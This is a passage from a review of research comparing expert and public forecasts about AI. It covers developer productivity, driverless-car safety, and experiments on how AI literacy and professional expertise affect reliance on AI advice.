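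The groups also differed over how much AI helps them now. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of the staff and 26 per cent of the public said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. The staff may have better tools and work that is better suited to AI. But people's own estimates of time saved can be badly wrong.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, checked estimates of this kind in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers to work on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most chose the code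 editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

Before each draw, the programmers forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues also described the study to 54 machine learning experts and 34 economists, asked them to predict the result, and offered most of them up to $50 for accurate predictions. The table expresses the answers as the time needed with AI to do a task that takes an hour without it.

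| | Change in time with AI | Minutes for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 46 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but it made the work take longer. The machine learning experts predicted no better than the economics experts. The programmers, who were the task experts, came closest, but after doing the work they still thought AI had saved nearly as much time as they had forecast. They could tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

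The trial also tested the programmers' reliance on AI, because they could leave it off whenever they thought it wouldn't help. If they had used it only where it saved time, tasks where AI was allowed should have taken no longer than tasks where it wasn't. Some programmers said they had used AI more than usual because of the experiment, but their slowdown was similar to everyone else's. A few found that AI made the work less tiring, which might justify some extra time.

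Becker and colleagues found several likely causes. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and their contributors knew unwritten conventions that the AI did not follow. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and repairing its output. Earlier experiments on simpler, self-contained tasks had found time savings of 21 and 56 per cent. The machine learning experts' forecast of 38 per cent is almost exactly halfway between those figures, so the experts may have assumed similar savings on harder work.

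The study had only 16 programmers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The slowdown was also measured only in experienced programmers working on code they knew well. METR (2025) considered it a less robust finding than people's poor estimates of how much time AI saves.

### What happened with newer tools

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18 per cent less time with AI and the new ones 4 per cent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimates a time saving of 6 per cent overall and 5 to 25 per cent depending on the kind of work.

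The true saving was probably larger, because by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder.

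Evidence from late 2026 also points to faster work, though neither of the two main studies repeats the original comparison. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone used AI, the result measures the gain from the newer model over the older one, rather than over working without AI.

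The other study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined whether AI was speeding up AI development across a whole company. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Different ways of analysing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

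The machine learning experts were probably right that AI would save programmers time, but they were too early in expecting it to do so for experienced programmers in spring 2025. A software company that relied on their forecast then would have planned for time savings it did not get.

### Driverless cars

Driving allows a better comparison, because crashes are recorded and both experts and the public have given opinions. In 2024, about half of Pew's experts, but only a fifth of the public, thought AI could already drive better than professional drivers. The American Automobile Association (AAA) asked US drivers a different question in early 2025, and reported in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) that 61 per cent would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. Another 13 per cent would trust one, up from 9 per cent the year before.

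Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of September 2025 they had driven 127 million miles. According to Waymo's published safety data, they had about 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 4 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was about 90 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

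Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, analysed crashes over an earlier 56.7 million miles by type in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The greatest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions, which were 96 per cent rarer than among human drivers. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common. The crash reports came from a public federal database, but Waymo supplied the mileage.

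Insurance claims are a second measure, and insurers have their own reasons to count them carefully. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. The researchers came from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, so the study was only partly independent.

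Abdel-Aty and Ding, academics with no link to Waymo, found more mixed results in *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (2024), which compared the circumstances of crashes involving automated and ordinary cars. Automated driving was associated with a lower chance of a crash in most circumstances, but a higher chance when turning and at dawn or dusk. Their crash records didn't include miles driven, so the results can suggest where automated cars do relatively badly but not how often they crash.

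These results support the experts who said that AI could drive well. They do not show that people who are afraid to ride are wrong about Waymo, because the AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general and respondents may have been thinking of any company's car. Fear also doesn't fully determine who rides, since some people ride despite it and others stay away for other reasons. By spring 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

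Experts have been less reliable about when driverless cars would arrive. In a 2015 TED talk, Chris Urmson, who then led the Google project that became Waymo, said that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure the boy would not need one. When that time was up, hardly anyone in the United States could hail a driverless car. In 2020, the builders' forecasts looked much too optimistic and the sceptical public looked closer to the truth.

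### What the crash comparison leaves out

Deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo's death rate and that of human drivers over the distance Waymo had driven by September 2025. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate *r* would have a probability of e^(−*rM*) of driving *M* miles without a death. This falls to 5 per cent when *rM* is about 3, which requires 275 million miles. Over Waymo's 127 million miles, the probability would be about one in four.

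Pew asked about professional drivers, whereas Waymo compares its cars with all drivers on the same roads, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A sober taxi driver probably has fewer crashes than that average. With an 80 per cent reduction, Waymo may be better than professionals too, but the published comparison does not measure this.

Waymo also chooses where to operate. Its benchmark accounts for location, so easy streets alone do not explain the result, but a record from Phoenix and San Francisco is weak evidence of how its cars would handle a snowy road in Minnesota. Other companies' cars may be much worse. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the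 incident. People who distrust the company behind a car therefore have a reason to do so, however well its software compares with others.

Some failures do not appear in crash statistics. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its taxis had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, where drivers must wait for children to cross. That December, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the streets. Incidents like these can matter to a parent or an ambulance crew even if nobody is hurt. Crash rates also don't measure how large a safety margin people want before they accept driverless cars.

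### The forecast about lorry drivers

The experts Pew surveyed were also about twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for lorry drivers over the next 20 years (62 per cent against 33). If they expect this because they think more highly of automated driving, Waymo's record supports part of that opinion.

But manufacturers, insurers, regulators and unions can all delay the loss of a job that software is able to do. In spring 2025, Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks, it put an employee back in the seat to observe because the lorry's manufacturer asked it to, though Aurora said its system did not need one. The experts' forecast about jobs extends to the 2040s, so it could still prove right.

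### Direction, size and timing

AI experts' recent forecasts of what AI will be able to do have been more accurate than those of the public and superforecasters. But over the 18 months Todd examined, the experts' errors were mostly in the same direction, whereas a calibrated group would have been too high about as often as too low. The period is also short, and more cautious forecasts can prove right, as they did when driverless cars failed to arrive by 2020.

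The METR trial is the only one of these tests in which AI experts predicted how well a deployment would work and someone then measured the result. Their predictions were no more accurate than economists' and less accurate than the programmers'. Nobody asked lay users for a prediction, so the trial can't show whether experts would have been more accurate. The public might have come closer to the measured slowdown, but perhaps only because they expect less of AI whatever the task.

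Experts have thus underestimated how well AI would do on tests while overestimating how much it would help in a workplace. One likely reason for the overestimates is that experts focus on what the model can do and give too little weight to obstacles such as old code and cautious manufacturers. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists probably underestimated the rest of a doctor's job. Experts' opinions are therefore more useful for judging whether a kind of system will improve than for judging what a particular hospital or software team would gain by installing one this year. Measuring that gain requires timing the work with and without the system.

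## Experiments on whether knowing about AI improves reliance

Participants in reliance experiments use an AI themselves and decide when to accept its answers, whereas the machine learning experts in the METR trial predicted how well AI would work for other people. If knowing about AI improves reliance, participants who know more about it should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

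Most of these experiments compare participants by how much they already know about AI. Very few teach people about AI and then test whether they rely on it better, although only that design can show whether the knowledge itself improves reliance. Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were usually less inclined to use it, but this doesn't show that they rely on it better, because someone reluctant to use AI can still accept its bad advice.

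### People with AI training

In 2020, Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists misused tools meant to explain how machine learning models reach their outputs, an early sign that technical training does not guarantee good judgment about AI.

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in plain English, another described each move without a reason, and the third showed numbers.

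The numbers came from the form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) used to train the robots. The program learns a score for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest score. The scores therefore show which move the robot will choose, but not why, such as whether it is avoiding a boulder or heading for the food. Both groups trusted these numbers more than they should have, and the group with an AI background was more likely to do so. Ehsan and colleagues found that the two groups had different reasons. People trained in AI are used to numbers that carry useful information, which may lead them to assume that any numbers do.

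Participants rated the robots on qualities such as intelligence and how much confidence they inspired, but did not have to accept or reject any advice. The experiment therefore measured attitudes toward the robots, and the AI-trained group might still have caught mistakes if the robots had made any.

Today's AI systems mostly give explanations in prose, which can also mislead people. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and overconfidence, describes an experiment with 301 participants on explanations written by language models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling which were right.

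### The aircraft task

The largest experiment on AI knowledge and reliance, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), had 9,000 participants in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and said whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds per round.

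In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. A random draw decided whether the recommendation was right, regardless of the description.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining knowledge (two quiz questions), familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) and experience (programming and using AI applications). They expected people with no background to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to fall in between. They reasoned that people with a little background would know enough to feel informed but not enough to see AI's limits. The table shows the estimated chance that someone changed their answer after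 advice from an AI.

| Chance of changing an answer (%) | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19 | 29 | 22 |
| Experience | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| Knowledge | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| All three combined | 20 | 25 | 16 |

The figures in every row rise and then fall, as the theory predicts, but the curve is shallow and uncertain at the high end. In the published equation for the combined score, the 16 per cent corresponds to a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest scores anyone had, around 0.9, the equation gives about 19 per cent, nearly the same as for people with no background.

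In the equation, reliance also peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31. The raw averages, which don't adjust for factors such as age and country, peak earlier, near the middle of the sample. So for most people in the experiment, more background went with more reliance, and the evidence that reliance then falls comes from a minority. Even that minority had far less background than AI researchers, since only 25 of the 9,016 people in the data answered both quiz questions correctly.

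Skill at the task mattered about as much as AI background. After AI advice, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right.

### Why changing fewer answers may not help

The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to change them. Suppose Owen plays 100 rounds and identifies 60 aircraft correctly on his own. The AI is right in 50 rounds and disagrees with him in 50. In 20 of those disagreements, he is wrong and the AI is right. In the other 30, he is right and the AI is wrong.

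If Owen changes his answer in 25 of the 50 rounds without being able to tell when the AI is right, he corrects about 10 mistakes, makes about 15 new ones, and ends up with 55 right. If he changes only 20, he ends up with 56. But if he spots all 20 rounds where the AI is right and makes only 5 bad changes, he ends up with 75. The difference between the middle and the ends of the curve is therefore about one aircraft in a hundred, while choosing well adds about 20.

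Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people who did poorly in the practice rounds, the share of answer changes that went from wrong to right, rather than right to wrong, rose with AI background from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. This is better evidence than the curve that AI knowledge improves reliance, but it covers only people who were unsure of their own ability. They may also have differed in more than AI background, such as in how carefully they looked at the pictures.

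### Army cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets study how to work with AI as part of their training, and 14 per cent of them answered both quiz questions correctly.

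In the easier rounds, where looking carefully at the aircraft was enough to find the right answer, cadets made a mistake by following the AI in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, the figures were about 8 per cent for cadets and about 18 per cent for the public.

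The two groups had almost the same overall trust in AI (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for the public, on a scale from 0 to 1). Cadets were more excited about AI but also more worried about its dangers, and less inclined to think it more accurate than people. The overall trust score didn't show these differences, just as Ruth's overall trust in the X-ray program didn't show how well she used it.

The data don't clearly show that AI training explains the cadets' results. AI background had no detectable effect once the analysis controlled for being a cadet. Cadets also have military training, were competitively selected and expect to make decisions of this kind at work. They took the test three years after the public did, and ChatGPT came out in between. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that training was the cause.

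The cadets did not seem to make better use of correct advice than the public did. According to the published count, cadets rejected it in 44 per cent of trials and the public rejected it in 45 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because the count may include rounds where the AI agreed with the participant. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the count covered every easier round with AI advice. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The experiment is good evidence that cadets were better at resisting wrong advice, but weak evidence about how they treated correct advice.

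The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested as for other advisers, whereas the matched public made almost no distinction. Relying more on well-tested advisers would be sensible with real systems, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

### Chatbots and fact-checking

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested a more typical use of AI than recognising aircraft under time pressure. It gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with four possible answers and a chatbot's answer, which was right for half of the questions. Participants could question the chatbot further or look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

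After answering the questions, participants rated their familiarity with seven AI and chatbot terms. When the chatbot was wrong, people who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure had about 50 per cent higher odds of answering correctly. That would raise a 20 per cent chance of a right answer to about 27 per cent.

Yet people who knew more about chatbots were not significantly less likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers. Both results can be true because there were four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one. People who knew more may have been better at finding the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. Or they may have agreed with slightly fewer wrong answers, and the experiment may have had too few participants to detect the difference.

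Trust had a clearer effect. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to accept the chatbot's answers, whether they were right or wrong. An increase of one standard deviation in trust roughly doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer and raised the odds of accepting a right one by about 70 per cent.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers was mostly habit. Yazan and colleagues found that 82 participants opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Knowing more about chatbots did not make people significantly more likely to check. Opening more ordinary websites did not make people more accurate, but consulting another AI system did.

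### Confidence without accuracy

People who know more about AI may also overestimate how well they use it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. They had ChatGPT open beside each problem and had to send it at least one message before answering.

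In a study by Fernandes and colleagues, participants who used AI scored about 3 points higher than people in an earlier study who had worked without it. But they overestimated their own scores by about 4 points, so a typical participant got 13 answers right and thought it was 17. Participants also completed a 31-item questionnaire on AI literacy, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Those who scored higher on the questionnaire were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. The researchers found the same overall pattern in a second study of 452 people, in which they paid participants for accurate estimates and added a group that worked without AI.

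To explain the result, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. Someone can know how a language model predicts words without knowing how to check an argument it has written.

Another explanation is that participants rated their own AI literacy after doing the logic problems. As in the surveys, self-ratings mix knowledge with confidence, so people who think highly of themselves may have overrated both their literacy and their results.

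Overestimating one's score is also different from overreliance, because the participants may have misjudged their own reasoning rather than accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers. But someone who believes 17 of 20 answers are right has little reason to check them.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, did not find this overconfidence. Participants predicted their scores on a final test of six questions, and on average every group guessed too low. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and people who had used it without any further help underestimated theirs by 0.53. The differences between groups could be due to chance. If participants took the final test without AI, as the study's interest in deskilling suggests, the two experiments need not conflict, because people may overestimate what they have achieved with ChatGPT and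 still have a fair idea of what they can do alone.

### Is this a Dunning-Kruger effect?

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who do badly at a task tend to overestimate how well they did, while people who do well slightly underestimate it. They argued that the skills needed to do something well are also needed to recognise when it has gone badly. Many people now say that AI makes this effect stronger, because it lets beginners produce work that looks expert.

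The law test suggests the opposite. People without AI showed the usual pattern, but it disappeared among people using ChatGPT, who overestimated themselves whether they had done well or badly. Koch therefore rejects the popular claim. The original effect involves how well people do and how well they think they did. AI adds a third factor, the quality of the finished work, which can improve without the user understanding more. If people judge themselves by the finished work, everyone's confidence goes up, even if they contributed little.

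This account fits the evidence from the law test, but it was developed from that evidence. Koch reviewed existing studies and collected no new data, so the account still needs a test that could show it is wrong. One prediction is that explanations will improve people's judgment if they show where the AI's reasoning differs from the user's, but not if they are merely fluent.

Some researchers doubt that the original effect is psychological. If everyone guessed they got 14 out of 20, people who got 10 would overestimate by 4 and people who got 18 would underestimate by 4, even though neither group had any insight into its performance. Fernandes and colleagues mention this criticism but point to large studies that have found the effect again. ChatGPT may also bring people's scores closer together, which would leave fewer very low and very high scorers to show the pattern.

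Horowitz and Kahn call their curve a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect too, but the name fits poorly because their participants did not estimate their own knowledge of AI. The experiment therefore can't show whether people with a little background were overconfident about what they knew. Those people may have changed more answers simply because they liked AI more.

More teaching should help if beginners are the ones who trust AI too much. But if AI raises almost everyone's confidence, including that of people who know a lot about it, people may need to find out when they were wrong.

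### Lessons and feedback

Chiang and Yin tested short machine learning lessons for lay people in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Lessons about programs that give a single prediction may not work as well for chatbots that can generate arguments for their answers.

Newer experiments have tried to change how people work with AI instead of teaching them how it works. *Designing Against Deskilling* gave some participants feedback about their own thinking, others rewards for effort, and a third group both. The feedback made people hand less of their thinking to the AI. But none of the three approaches significantly improved people's predictions of their own scores.

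Experience might also teach people that an AI is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). They asked psychology students 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then had them discuss five of the questions with a chatbot, GPT-4.5, told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

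Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many students the chatbot persuaded in the fifth conversation.

| | Feedback | Chatbot had always been right | Chatbot had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Experiment 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

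The first two experiments ended with a question the student had been unsure about, and the chatbot's final answer was right about half the time. Experiment 3 was a harder test because it ended with a question the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent, so everyone the chatbot persuaded gave up a right answer.

Without feedback, the chatbot's past accuracy made no significant difference to how often students followed its advice. In experiment 3, nearly half the students changed their minds about something they had been almost certain of after a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row disagreed. The instructions in the first two experiments warned students that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. In experiment 2, students rated the always-wrong chatbot as being wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against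 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed it just as often.

Feedback made students much less willing to follow a bad chatbot, but it also made them more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong. In experiment 3, one chatbot gave four right answers and then a wrong one. The wrong answer persuaded 67 per cent of students who had received feedback and 38 per cent of those who hadn't. The feedback gave students good reason to expect another right answer, but knowing how reliable the chatbot was in general did not help them spot its one mistake.

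Conversation made students more likely to accept wrong answers. In Experiment 3, among students who received no feedback, an always-wrong source persuaded 48 per cent of those who talked with it and 16 per cent of those who saw only a one-line statement of its answer. People who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, were the best at resisting persuasion.

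Jones and colleagues asked students about their expertise in physics, logic and probability, but not in AI, so we don't know whether students who understood language models would have resisted better. They might have been warier from the start, but nobody can tell which of two answers to a physics question is correct just from knowing how a neural network works.

### Knowing that AI makes mistakes and spotting them

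Knowledge of AI seems to affect how much people rely on it, but there is less evidence that it helps them choose which answers to accept. The best evidence that such knowledge reduces overreliance comes from the cadets, though something else about them may explain the result. The chatbot experiment found a benefit for accuracy but no clear fall in the number of wrong answers people accepted. The law test suggests that AI literacy can raise confidence without making it more accurate, but participants rated their own literacy.

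These results are probably mixed because people with a general knowledge of AI know that a system makes mistakes, but not which of its answers are wrong. To find a particular mistake, they usually need to know the subject, have a way to check the answer, or learn how similar answers turned out. A user who knows only that chatbots invent facts can become more suspicious of everything they say, and will then reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

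People also need a realistic idea of their own ability. Koch describes an experiment with 249 participants in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. AI experts could make this mistake outside their field.

The studies also measured different things as AI knowledge. Two quiz questions, a list of familiar terms and a 31-item self-assessment may each identify different people as knowledgeable. The results could differ because of the measures as much as the tasks, and an experiment that used several measures on the same people would help to separate the two.

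None of these experiments measured how often working AI researchers accepted right and wrong advice. The closest studies looked at how data scientists and people with an AI background used or perceived explanations. Researchers have also tested physicians trained in AI, but a doctor who has taken an AI course is still mainly an expert in medicine. The claim that AI experts rely on AI more accurately than the public is therefore almost untested.

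A moderately sized study could test this. If lay users accepted 40 per cent of wrong answers and AI researchers accepted 30 per cent, a study in which each person judged one wrong answer would need about 360 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need fewer if each person judged several. Pew's survey of 1,013 AI experts suggests that recruiting enough of them is feasible. The questions would need to come from a subject in which neither group had special training. Right and wrong advice would need to appear in equal numbers, so that general suspicion of AI would not be mistaken for good judgment.

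## How professionals respond when the AI they use is wrong

Professionals often notice more of an AI's mistakes than lay users do, but in experiments they still accept many wrong answers and reject some right ones. Users can't identify wrong answers from general knowledge of AI, but they might from skill in the task. Many deployments rely on that skill. For example, radiologists check a program's reading of a scan, and pilots check the cockpit computer's output, because they are expected to catch mistakes that a lay user would miss.

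### Pilots and automated warnings

Much of the early research on automation bias (following a system instead of checking) was about flying. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which relying on the automation could lead them to miss a problem or follow a false message. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Pilots also tended to remember seeing signs that confirmed the automation's messages when there had been none, so their own reports of having checked are weak evidence that they did.

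People might miss the same problems without automation. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report for NASA, using a simpler simulation with 80 students. The students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced when a gauge or the map needed a response. Skitka told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid was not always accurate.

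The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them. Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for students without it.

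These students trusted the aid less than it deserved, guessing that 82 per cent of its instructions were right when 94 per cent were. They still overrelied on it, perhaps because steering took most of their attention.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member didn't reduce either kind of error, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. Telling students that they must check each instruction had no clear effect. Explaining automation bias to them cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. In a related study at NASA, two-person crews of real pilots also showed the bias.

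Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Skitka's results with students, however, suggest that the right training can reduce it, at least for errors of commission. Parasuraman and Manzey explain the bias mainly by attention. People watch an automated task less when other tasks compete with it, and practice alone does not correct this.

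### Misleading suggestions on medical scans

Radiologists can usually check an AI's suggestion only by looking at the image themselves. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

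| Mammograms rated correctly (%) | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still rated most of the images incorrectly. The table doesn't include readings made without a suggestion, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made alone.

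Inexperienced radiologists typically rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2 out of 10, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Anyone who believes both has good reason to defer to the AI. If the radiologists were mistaken, it was in rating the AI too highly, which its run of ten right answers had encouraged.

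In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

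This is limited evidence of complete protection, since there were apparently only three readers at each level. The task may also have been easier to check, because a mark on an artery directs the reader to one spot, whereas a BI-RADS rating sums up a whole image.

Warnings about a system do not seem to be enough to stop professionals from following its mistakes. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after researchers had told them that the system was unreliable. Another study it cites found that an AI assistant made pathologists more accurate overall but led them to make mistakes on hard cases, much as Skitka's aid did with the students.

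### Doctors with AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to judge their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

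Other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free recommendations and 73.3 per cent with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20). The physician's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1 per cent with flawed ones, a difference of 18 points after adjustment.

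Only three of the six cases contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the drop on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on people who read the bad advice was probably larger.

Wrong AI advice clearly affected these physicians. But all 44 had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped them. Some of the drop may also reflect the loss of good advice on three cases rather than harm from bad advice. A group with no AI recommendations would have separated the two effects, but the trial didn't include one.

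### Professionals who turn down good advice

The opposite error is also common among professionals. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) measured how far people moved their estimates after receiving advice. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 40 per cent likely, an algorithm estimates 60 per cent, and the forecaster settles on 45. The forecaster has moved 5 of a possible 20 points, so the weight on the advice is 0.25.

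Lay people generally gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. These professionals worked in national security, according to the research company NSI's summary of a talk by Logg. They also discounted advice from other people, so they may have been reluctant to take any advice rather than suspicious of algorithms.

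Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found something similar among radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. About 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while seeing the patient's clinical history did.

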